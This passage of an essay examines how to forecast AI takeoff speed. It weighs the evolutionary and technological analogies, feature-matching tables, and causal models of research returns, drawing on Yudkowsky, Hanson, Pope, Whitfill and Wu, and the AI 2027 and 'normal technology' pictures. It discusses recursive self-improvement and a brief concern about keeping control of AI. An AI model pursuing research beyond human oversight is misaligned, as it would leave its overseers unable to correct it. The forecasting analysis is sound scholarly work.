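The scores rate how likely each comparison is to hold, not how much it matters, so the totals of 25 for the analogies and 20 for the disanalogies don't show that AI mostly resembles evolution. The comparison of neuron counts, for example, scores 4, so it probably holds, but it has little bearing on jumps. Neuron count is also a poor guide to ability, since African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. The disanalogies don't all favour a continuous takeoff either. The most certain one, that AI could copy and improve itself in ways no animal can, is an argument for a takeoff even more abrupt than the rise of humans.

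Some rows are also out of date. Describing AI as trained for specific tasks was reasonable in 2021, but current models write, program and do research. The survey anticipated such changes. A forecaster can revise one row without reconsidering the rest, which is harder with an overall weight.

The survey concludes that forecasters first need to know which properties of AI and the analogy have to match, and why. It describes evolution as a sensible comparison if treated only as an analogy, and as more reliable for showing that something is plausible than for supplying numbers. It does not assess how much weight evolutionary arguments should get relative to economic ones.

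It is also unsettled which parts of AI development correspond to which parts of evolution. Steven Byrnes, whose distinction between outer and inner algorithms the survey adapted, discusses a different pairing in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, in which evolution corresponds to gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, and the brain corresponds to the trained network. Byrnes argues that this analogy requires three things: an automated search finds the intelligent system, the search does most of the design work, and the system can then think without further help from the search. He accepts that two of these may hold for future AI, but not all three. He prefers to compare the genome to the program that engineers write, and a human lifetime of learning to the training run, which puts engineers in evolution's place.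 Whether a forecaster considers AI development a blind search will therefore depend on whether they compare evolution to gradient descent or to engineers.

### From a list to a forecast

To turn a list like this into a forecast, the forecaster identifies features, explains how each one makes jumps more or less likely, scores how closely AI resembles each analogy on each feature, and combines the scores. Forecasting researchers have tried a related procedure, called structured analogies, on other subjects.

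The need for a mechanism is an old theme in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates it with a table devised by the philosopher Mary Hesse, with one column for the familiar case and one for the new case. The rows show what the two cases share, and each column shows how the features of a single case are connected, for instance by cause and effect. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. If Reid's argument is put in this table, the similarities across the rows are impressive, but the Earth column gives little reason to think that these features produce life.

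John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless it is known to be irrelevant, which would justify counting matches. *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, a dissertation on what separates good analogies from bad ones, starts from Hesse's stricter principle, which requires causal relations between the known similarities and the similarity the argument predicts. The stricter rule is better for takeoff because most of the many features that AI and evolution share have nothing to do with jumps.

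The history of missiles shows how much understanding a mechanism can improve a forecast. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must first reach a speed that Grace puts at roughly 7,000 knots. Aeroplanes in the 1950s were far slower. Unless aircraft caught up first, the first missile with enough range was bound to raise the speed of delivering weapons across the ocean by hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace thinks that someone following the trends in rockets could plausibly have predicted this jump. A forecaster who knew only that large jumps are rare in technology would have missed it.

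The mechanism behind a past event can also rule it out as an analogy. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applies this reasoning to the rise of humans. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI's abilities across many domains. Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because culture let them pass on some of what they learned, while other animals lose nearly all of their learning when they die. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through evolution.

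AI developers have no such waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of millions of small ones that they then delete. Pope concludes that if this mechanism explains the human leap and does not apply to AI, forecasters have no reason to refer to evolution.

The explanation fits what is known about chimpanzees. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates general, social and cultural skills, and suggests that chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills but lack language, imitation and teaching. Still, Pope's conclusion is only as certain as his account of the cause. Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent sure of that account and would otherwise give evolution a weight of 0.3. With the invented probabilities used earlier, 0.8 for a jump on the evolutionary analogy and 0.1 on the technological one, the combined chance of a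 jump is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.31, or about 14 per cent. That is down from 31 per cent, but still above the 10 per cent given by the technological analogy alone. Pope also thinks that a fast takeoff could happen for reasons unrelated to evolution, such as AI systems taking over AI research or seeking out training data that gives them new abilities. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture.

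Combining the scores is the step with the least guidance. The usual philosophical account of analogy covers one familiar case and one new one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this account does not accommodate reasoning from several cases at once. The philosopher Paul Bartha developed a more detailed set of tests for how the features of a case are connected. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that these tests rely on vague terms such as "relevant" and "critical" and include no rule for combining them into a precise conclusion. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal scheme for analogical reasoning exists, so a forecaster who wants a number has to supply their own rule for combining the scores.

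Forecasters can avoid this step by using different analogies for different questions. They might use evolution's total computation to estimate an upper limit on what human-level AI requires, and the history of electricity or computers to estimate how quickly firms will adopt it. Neither analogy then needs a weight, although forecasters still have to check that their answers are consistent. This use of analogies is sensible and probably the least controversial, but it cannot settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because they apply the two analogies to the same question, whether AI's abilities will jump.

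### An example with five features

The following table applies the method to that question. The features and scores are illustrative, and a supporter of either analogy could dispute several of them.

| Feature | How it could affect jumps | Evolution | Technology | AI resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the search | A blind search can neglect easy improvements, which later arrive together | Blind | Directed | Technology |
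| Number of competitors | Rivals use up easy improvements and stop one project getting far ahead | Few species near human ability | Many firms | Technology |
| Visible intermediate products | Useful early versions attract investment, leaving fewer gains for later | Few | Many | Technology |
| Speed of feedback | Quick results allow improvement in small steps | One generation | Days to years | Technology |
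| Ability to improve the search itself | Each gain makes the next one come sooner | Yes, through culture | Rarely | Evolution |

AI matches technology on four features and evolution on one. A forecaster who counts matches would therefore give technology a weight of 0.8 and evolution a weight of 0.2. With the same invented probabilities as before, the chance of a jump is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24 per cent.

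Another forecaster might treat the ability to improve the search as decisive. AI systems already help to build their successors. If they came to do nearly all of the research, progress could accelerate so much that the number of competing firms and the quality of last year's products would hardly matter. This forecaster would choose the evolutionary analogy and put the chance of a jump at 80 per cent. Someone persuaded by Pope could use the same rule to reach the opposite conclusion. They would treat as decisive the fact that evolution wasted nearly everything its creatures learned, whereas AI developers do not. They would therefore reject the evolutionary analogy and use the technological one, which gives 10 per cent.

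All three forecasters could agree on every entry in the table, but they disagree about how much each feature matters, which the table doesn't show.

### Why two analogies cannot fix the weights

A forecaster might hope to learn from the analogies themselves how much each feature matters. The simplest way to set this up is to let each feature add a fixed amount to the chance of a jump:

P(jump) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

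Each *x* is 1 if the case is like evolution on the corresponding feature and 0 if it is like technology. The features are in the same order as in the table, so *w*₅ is the weight on the ability to improve the search. The baseline *b* is the chance of a jump when the case is like technology on every feature.

Technology has a 0 for every feature, which gives *b* = 0.1. Evolution has a 1 for every feature, which gives *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ + *w*₅ = 0.8. The five weights must therefore add up to 0.7. There are two equations and six unknowns, so infinitely many sets of weights fit both analogies perfectly.

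The forecast depends on which weights are chosen. AI has a 1 only for the ability to improve the search, so its chance of a jump is 0.1 + *w*₅. If the five features share the 0.7 equally, each gets 0.14 and the forecast is 24 per cent, the same as from counting. The forecast rises to 80 per cent if the ability to improve the search gets all of the 0.7, and falls to 10 per cent if it gets none. As long as no weight is negative, the analogies show only that the forecast for AI lies between their two forecasts, which the forecaster already knew before drawing up the table.

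Some weights might well be negative. In the table, quick feedback counts as a reason to expect gradual progress, but it also lets researchers make more discoveries in a year. Suppose the second effect is stronger, so that evolution's slow feedback lowered the probability of a jump by 0.1. The other four weights must then add up to 0.8. If the ability to improve the search carries all of that weight, the forecast for AI is 90 per cent, higher than the forecast from either analogy.

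Using more cases is the obvious remedy. Six could be enough to fix the six unknowns if their features differed in the right ways and the chance of a jump in each were known exactly, but forecasters observe only whether a jump happened, so they would need many more. Treating "technology" as many separate cases would help. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looks at 50 technologies, finds plausible large jumps in 12 of them, and guesses that about 4 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large and robust discontinuity. Four jumps are very few for estimating five weights. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of at least ten years, but they come from only 20 trends, and jumps within the same trend are not independent evidence.

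The cases also tend to combine several possible causes. For nuclear weapons, Grace lists a newly discovered physical phenomenon, a sharp rise in spending, a late realisation that such weapons were possible, and a critical mass below which a chain reaction cannot sustain itself. Any of these might explain the jump, and the case alone cannot show which did. None of them is in the five-feature table, although a threshold is one of the most common reasons people give for expecting a jump in AI.

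The problem is worse for AI, because its forecast in the formula depends only on *b* and *w*₅. Ships, bridges and explosives do not design their successors, so *x*₅ is 0 for each of them, and no number of such cases can help us estimate *w*₅. Evolution has this feature, but it also has the other four. A useful case would be a technology that improved its own development but otherwise resembled other technologies. Computers may come closest, since engineers use them to design better computers, but people still do much of that work.

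### Interactions between features

Adding up the features assumes that each has the same effect regardless of the others, which is hard to believe here. An AI system that invents better training methods will speed up progress if researchers can test its ideas within days, but will make little difference if each test takes twenty years. Having many competitors also matters more when intermediate products are visible, because rivals can copy an improvement sooner if it appears in a product they can examine.

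The formula can include such effects through an extra term for each pair of features. Five features make ten pairs, so the unknowns rise from 6 to 16. If any combination of features may behave in its own way, there are 32 combinations. We have forecasts for only two of them, one from evolution and one from technology, and AI, as scored in the table, belongs to a third. Neither analogy combines quick feedback with a strong ability to improve the search, which is the combination that worries many people who expect a fast takeoff. Because this combination is new, we cannot predict its effects from similarity to past cases.

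### Choosing features to suit the conclusion

Feature matching was meant to improve on reference class tennis, but forecasters can still favor their preferred analogy by choosing how to divide the features. A forecaster who expects a jump could divide the ability to improve the search into five abilities: writing code, designing experiments, inventing training methods, generating training data and designing computer chips. If AI matched evolution on each, the count would change from four to one for technology to five to four for evolution, without any new information. A forecaster who doesn't expect a jump could respond by dividing visible products into chatbots, coding tools and image generators.

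How each feature is described matters as much as how many features are counted. The five-feature table counts self-improvement as a resemblance to evolution, since culture gave humans a faster way to improve than natural selection. The 2021 survey counts it as a difference, since organisms cannot easily rewrite their own genes. Under the survey's description, AI would not match evolution on any of the five features, and a simple count would put the chance of a jump at its lowest value, 10 per cent. But AI's ability to improve itself would be unchanged, and it would still be a reason to expect a fast takeoff. Resemblance to evolution matters only as a clue to what makes progress jump, so when a feature's resemblance and its effect on jumps suggest different forecasts, the forecaster should go by the effect.

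Agreeing on the features and scoring rules before anyone calculates a result would prevent some bias. Requiring a mechanism for each feature would also help, because five forms of self-improvement that all work by speeding up research share one mechanism and should count once. Some bias would remain, since people who know the debate can usually tell which side a proposed feature will help.

### What the table is good for

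The best defence of feature matching is that it shows where people disagree, not that it produces a reliable number. People can disagree about an analogy even when their forecasts are identical, and a single weight can hide this.

Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of a jump at 31 per cent, as someone who gave evolution an overall weight of 0.3 would. One expects AI to improve its own development and adds 21 percentage points to a baseline of 10 for that reason. The other thinks AI will contribute little to research, but adds the same 21 points because developers search almost as blindly as evolution did and may stumble on a powerful change that everyone has overlooked. If good evidence then showed that AI could not do useful research, the first forecaster would have to lower the estimate to 10 per cent, while the second would have no reason to change it, a difference that can't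 be inferred from their shared weight of 0.3.

The replies to Pope show the same benefit. One reader accepted that culture could explain how early humans pulled ahead of their relatives, but pointed out that farming societies later pulled ahead of other humans who already had culture. If human progress jumped twice, the end of one bottleneck cannot be the whole explanation. In the discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, another reader proposed a feature that Pope had not listed. Language models at the time could not reliably keep learning on their own, unlike the game-playing system AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. The reader thought a fast takeoff might begin when someone made this work for language models. Archaeologists can study the first point and AI researchers can test the second, but both would struggle to test the claim that evolution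 deserves a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1.

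## The case for a causal model in place of a mixture

Weighting and feature matching both forecast AI from its resemblance to past cases. Yudkowsky would instead model the causes of progress. He accepts outside views when a new case comes from the same population as the old ones, but thinks they fail when the causes behind the old cases have changed.

### Draws from the same barrel

*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a student who planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now plans to finish another 8 days early. A sensible forecaster would predict 1 day early and ignore the student's reasons for expecting a different result, because many other students have similar records and whatever delayed this student before will probably do so again. Yudkowsky compares the forecast to predicting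 the next ball from a barrel after many have been drawn.

He thinks Hanson's four shifts in economic growth are too unlike self-improving AI to belong in the same reference class. Experiments on homework don't show that forecasters should accept Hanson's projection and ignore arguments about how AI would improve itself. People could also choose the comparison after the event. They will say that AI resembled the origin of life if one AI project suddenly pulls ahead, or the invention of farming if the whole economy speeds up.

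Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives signs of reference class tennis, one of which serves as a test. An outside view should work less well if the new case is less similar to the old cases than they are to one another. He has since said that a comparison that fails this test is only an analogy.

The result of the test depends on which similarities count. The record of technological jumps includes a pyramid, a steamship and a superconductor, and AI is not obviously less similar to these than they are to one another. But people designed all of them, and AI that did its own research would not share that feature. If the relevant similarity is the source of progress, past technological jumps are a fair reference class for AI while people do most AI research, but only an analogy once AI does it.

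Yudkowsky set a similar limit on extrapolation in *The Weak Inside View* (2008). He would not have bet against someone who extended Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power about every 18 months, from 2008 to 2015, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence. AI research may now be approaching that limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures in which the share of research and development work that the company's AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

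### When the causes of a trend change

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's Law kept the same slope after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Engineers produce Moore's Law, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend.

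Yudkowsky compares the mistake to one that the economist Robert Lucas criticised in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, known as the Phillips curve, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas argued that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model things the policy would not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists call these microfoundations. In Yudkowsky's analogy, Moore's Law corresponds to the Phillips curve, and replacing human engineers with AI corresponds to the change in policy.

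A good causal model can predict a change that past observations don't suggest, as happened with the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Someone who knew only these readings would have expected another plateau after the next pull, but Fermi predicted that the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction. Fermi knew that each neutron would now lead to slightly more than one new neutron, 1.0006 on average. The growth was slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the average had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

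Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands minds as well as Fermi understood uranium, so he limits himself to what he calls the "weak inside view". He reasons about causes, but draws only qualitative conclusions, and only where the arguments are lopsided. For example, he is confident that engineers who thought a million times faster would speed up technological progress, but he won't predict a doubling time. By simple arithmetic, computing speed would double in 18 months, then in 9, then in 4.5, and become infinite after 36 months. He does not believe this figure and uses the calculation only to show the direction of the effect.

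### Why a reference class needs a model

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), complains that people use "outside view" for almost anything, including trend lines, deference to experts and a dislike of strange-sounding ideas. He wants them to name their method instead. On his definitions, an analogy is like a reference class with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the similarities weak. One of his examples is being torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species, which is almost exactly the choice in the takeoff debate. Kokotajlo still uses analogies, but he objects when people give them credit for the success of reference classes on problems with many similar cases. He also denies that forecasting tournaments support averaging different methods with intuitive weights.

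Kokotajlo thinks the novelty of AI takeoff counts against using outside views, because an outside view would need past takeoffs to draw on. His post opens with someone's opposite claim, that forecasters must use outside views because nobody has ever seen a takeoff. A causal model can work for something entirely new, as when engineers landed people on the Moon without a record of earlier crewed landings.

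Manheim goes further and argues that even a good reference class depends on a model. In *Multitudinous outside views*, he considers where Tesla's share price will be in six months. For 90 per cent of the previous year it had been between $200 and $1,000, but it now stood at $1,800, so past prices were a bad guide. If share prices move randomly from their current level, a forecaster needs to know how much they usually move. Tesla's own history or that of similar companies can provide an estimate, and the choice between them matters much less. Manheim had used this kind of reasoning in a forecasting tournament, where he took the range of outcomes implied by the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a fixed price. He says he easily beat other forecasters who built models from past share prices.

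Better weights on past Tesla prices would not have helped, because the forecaster would still have been averaging the wrong quantity. The takeoff debate may also focus on the wrong quantity, since how often past technologies improved suddenly could matter less than how much extra research each further improvement required.

### What an average cannot express

If weights are positive and add up to one, a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in it. With the invented probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 used so far, the combined probability of a jump is between 0.1 and 0.8 whatever the weights. The same limit applies to averaging log-odds.

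This would be harmless if the two analogies together contained every important cause. But suppose AI improving AI would make a jump 95 per cent likely, or a shortage of chips would make it only 2 per cent likely. A weighted average of 0.8 and 0.1 must lie between them, so it can't produce either forecast. A third reference class would help only if its members shared the missing cause.

A causal model can include it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the quality of AI algorithms, *A*. If we ignore for now the computing power that researchers need for experiments, their equation becomes

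growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(φ − 1) × *L*^λ

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, further percentage improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve. The parameter λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work.

While people do the research, *L* depends on how many researchers the labs hire. Once AI can replace them, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(φ + λ − 1), so it rises over time if φ + λ is more than 1 and falls if it is less.

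The following example uses invented numbers. In both columns, progress under human researchers is a smooth 30 per cent a year.

| | Little duplication | Much duplication |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| λ | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Growth in human research labour | 20% a year | 37.5% a year |
| Growth in *A* under human researchers | 30% a year | 30% a year |
| Growth in *A* after AI takes over and *A* rises 16-fold | 60% a year | 23% a year |

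Someone who extended the past trend would predict 30 per cent in both cases, and averaging in other steady trends would not show the difference between them. The causal model shows it because it also uses the growth in research labour.

The example also shows a gap in Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's Law. He says that if chips had become so hard to improve that an explosion was impossible, human engineers could not have kept up exponential progress either. That is true if the amount of research stayed constant. In the right-hand column, people sustain exponential progress by adding researchers quickly, yet progress slows after AI takes over. Chan and colleagues note that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required much more research labour over time.

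Economists summarise the balance as *r*, the returns to research effort, which equals λ/(1 − φ) in this notation. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. It is 1.5 in the left column and 0.8 in the right. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, with wide uncertainty. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

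### Hanson's demand for tested abstractions

Hanson distrusts theories that people invent for situations they cannot observe. Yudkowsky quotes him as writing that it is "way too easy" to generate new mechanisms and abstractions. Hanson wants people to show that an abstraction is useful on familiar cases before applying it to distant ones. In *Vet Abstractions*, he later called this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk and suggested looking for examples, testing the abstract claim on them, and checking related abstractions against one another.

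Hanson also rejects the charge that his own comparison is superficial. In the discussion of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he says he had interpreted the pattern of growth shifts in terms of deeper causes, using social science ideas that Yudkowsky did not appreciate. Yudkowsky replies, in the discussion of *The Outside View’s Domain*, that "a deep principle times a surface analogy equals a surface analogy". Economic principles may explain human economies very well, but Hanson still has to show that they apply to an economy of superhuman minds.

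Yudkowsky asked Hanson how his rule would have worked before humans existed, when an observer could have tested abstractions only on other animals. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to anticipate humans. So the rule can fail when something new matters most. But the observer would have had no reliable way to tell a correct new theory from the many wrong ones, which is why Hanson wants the rule.

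His objection is strong against terms that nobody knows how to measure, such as "optimisation power", Yudkowsky's term for what engineers and natural selection have in common. It is weaker against the equation for research progress, because economists have used similar equations to study research in several industries, and forecasters can estimate *r* from existing AI research. Nobody has yet tested whether *r* stays the same when AI does the work.

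Self-improvement is also less new than Yudkowsky suggests. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View* pointed out that chip designers needed more help from computers with each generation just to keep up the old pace. Hanson argued more generally in the 2008 debate that anyone can derive growth to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and ignoring diminishing returns, but that real economies have many such loops and usually grow exponentially.

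Chan and colleagues acknowledge these earlier loops, and think AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. To see why this could matter, suppose a project consists of tasks that people must complete one after another. If machines do half of the work instantly, the project takes half as long, and if they do 90 per cent, it takes a tenth as long. In both cases, human speed still limits the project. That limit disappears only when machines do all of the work, although other limits may remain. Decades of partial automation are therefore weak evidence about the effects of full automation.

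### Free parameters

In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson argues that uncertainty weakens inside views too. A forecaster has to choose a probability distribution for a model's unknown parameters and decide which few factors to include. Hanson sees no general reason to prefer inside views when uncertainty is high, and thinks inside and outside views are usually about equally valuable. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

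Whitfill and Wu's results illustrate the problem. Their full model includes the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and a parameter, σ, for how easily labour can replace it. If σ is above 1, a larger AI workforce can make up for scarce chips, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully, and an explosion requires φ + λ to be above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, scarce chips hold back research however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires φ itself to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because even a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion.

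They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using how the labs' mix of staff and computing power changed with the cost of each. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible. When they assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models, the same data gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes an explosion very unlikely. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, but the newest models had grown so fast that an experiment on their scale had become more expensive.

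The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each lab's research computing, so they used a report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume it was always a third of the computing used for training. This implies that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Newer models leave similar choices open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows shortages of labour, data and several kinds of computing power to weaken the feedback from better AI to better research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments.

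A forecaster who cannot choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions will probably give each a probability and average the forecasts, which brings back the weights that the causal model was supposed to replace. But these weights are easier to improve than a weight on evolution, because labs could publish how they divide computing power between experiments and training, and researchers could test how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

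A more detailed model can also make a forecast worse. Manheim describes people who predicted COVID deaths by extending a simple curve and left a wide margin for error because they knew it was crude. Some then switched to an epidemic model, varied its infection rate and got a much narrower range. The model left out schools reopening and people avoiding one another as cases rose, so the actual outcome often fell outside that range. An AI forecaster who varies *r* but leaves out chip shortages could make the same mistake. In the discussion of *Multitudinous outside views*, another forecaster complains that Yudkowsky attacked only the use of a single reference class, when combining many weak ones might work much better. The COVID example partly supports this complaint, because a mixture at least keeps the range wide.

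### When "AI is different" becomes immune to evidence

Anyone who rejects past cases because the causes have changed can reject every inconvenient case in the same way. *But AI is Different* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this has happened in debates about AI risk. When sceptics mention that people have controlled other people for millennia, believers reply that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If the objection is a shortage of chips, they reply that a smarter system would find a way round it. Because nobody has specified the future system, believers can say it differs from any past case in whatever way their argument needs. According to the post, this is why some informed people put the risk at 1 per cent and others at 50. The post also argues that deductions about an unprecedented system deserve little trust, since historians still disagree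 about what ended slavery despite having full archives.

One commenter replied that this last point applies equally to people who confidently place AI in a reference class, and that the right response is wide uncertainty. Another thought the mechanism mattered more. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but nobody had clearly explained how they could, whereas AI already does some of it.

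The post's complaint is fair when the claimed difference has no measurable consequences, and Yudkowsky's weak inside view is vulnerable to it. A commenter objected in 2008 that a prediction without a date can never fail, and Yudkowsky answered that he could not make up numbers he did not have. His answer is honest, but it leaves other people little to check. The claim that *r* is above 1 is easier to check, because better estimates could show that *r* is below 1. Someone who says that AI breaks with the past can avoid the complaint by saying in advance which measurements would change their mind.

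### Analogies as inputs to a model

A forecaster who rejects a mixture can still use the historical cases. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* lists many growth curves, some exponential, some faster and some slower. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that AI's curve will be drawn from them at random. They all happened, under different conditions, so a good model of how intelligence produces progress should fit every one. He suggests, for example, modelling the improvement of chess programs as a result of computing power and programmers' time, instead of just extending the trend in their ratings.

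In a causal model, a case is evidence about a particular part of the model and needs no overall weight. Yudkowsky takes the fossil record as evidence that improvements in brain design did not become much harder to find, because the steps in human evolution did not each take ten times as long as the one before. Hardware and drug research show how quickly discoveries can become harder to make in engineering. The speed of past software projects shows how fast developers can test and release an improvement.

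A causal model can also produce forecasts outside the range of past cases, which an average cannot. Suppose that annual progress equals the gain from each round of improvement multiplied by the number of rounds per year. In one hypothetical past case, each round gained 20 units but took ten years, so progress was 2 units a year. In another, each round gained 1 unit and there were four rounds a year, so progress was 4 units a year. Any average of the two lies between 2 and 4. But AI would progress by 80 units a year if it had the large gains of the first case and the quick rounds of the second, and by only 0.1 units a year if it had the small gains and slow rounds.

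The forecaster still has to decide whether each part carries over to AI. Natural selection may have kept finding better brains because it started from a poor design, and engineers might run out of improvements sooner. If several fields give different values for the same parameter, the forecaster also has to weight them. As with durations, averaging the values would be misleading. If two equally relevant fields suggest an *r* of 0.8 and 1.5, the average of 1.15 implies that progress will certainly accelerate, whereas running the model separately with each value gives a one-half probability of acceleration.

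## The case for keeping the two pictures whole

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against merging whole pictures of AI's future. They think the two best-known pictures disagree so deeply about causes that a forecaster who takes parts from each may contradict themselves.

### Two causal accounts

The two pictures appeared two weeks apart in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the fastest part of that scenario. They begin with a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do the best human programmers' work in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They estimate that people working alone would then need about 4 years to reach the next stage, 19 more for the one after and 95 more for superintelligence,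 all with wide margins of error. They also estimate that AI would speed up this work by a factor of 5 at the start, 25 after the first stage and 250 after the second. In their median forecast, many decades of human work take about one year.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a much slower process. Companies have to turn new AI methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to adapt. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories. AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could safely expand their road tests only a little at a time. On this view, an AI system that improved its own design would still have to wait for road tests,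 drug trials and changes in the law.

Many people looked for a position between the two pictures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that mixing them may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They regard each picture as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary, methods and readings of the evidence support one another.

The dispute over how fast people are adopting AI is an example. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think the hours matter more, and see no clear sign that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Alexander, replying for the AI 2027 team in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, says hours are a poor measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. He also thinks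 the boldest users matter more than the most cautious, especially in AI companies, government and the armed forces. A forecaster who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption but expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 has to explain what will remove the obstacles to adoption. Alexander argues that companies with superintelligent AI could use it to get round them, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept this.

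Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". A forecaster who agrees should expect an outcome close to one of the two pictures and give little probability to anything in between, as in the mixture of a ten-week and a ten-year takeoff.

Some mixing is harmless, though. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic arguments barely overlap with their safety arguments, so a reader can coherently accept slow adoption and still doubt that people will easily keep control of AI. A picture can also be slightly wrong. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a new model from the AI 2027 team, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, mainly because the team lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. A forecast of superintelligence in the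 mid-2030s can therefore belong entirely to the AI 2027 picture, rather than being a compromise between the two.

### How the pictures relate to the two analogies

These pictures resemble the technological and evolutionary analogies but are not the same as them. The match is fairly good for *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for well-established patterns to apply unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. But they apply those patterns mainly to how AI spreads and affects society, while Christiano and AI Impacts were concerned with how abilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly but deny that the economy would change suddenly as a result.

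*AI 2027* fits the evolutionary analogy less well. Its forecast comes from a causal model of research, not from the rise of humans. Alexander writes that "there are no discontinuities in our model" and compares progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. Growth that steep could fail Christiano's test even though it is continuous.

Alexander argues that AI could surpass humans as clearly as Mozart surpassed a tree shrew in intelligence, even though nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. He adds that evolution on the African savannah put no particular pressure on people to become the best possible forecasters, so human ability is unlikely to be at the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reject ranking species on a single scale of intelligence. They attribute human power to tools and knowledge, since modern people differ little biologically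 from their distant ancestors.

A weight of 0.3 on the evolutionary analogy is therefore not the same as a 30 per cent belief in *AI 2027*. If AI methods improved suddenly but took decades to spread, the evolutionary analogy would have given the better forecast of AI's abilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about its effects.

### Where the two sides agree

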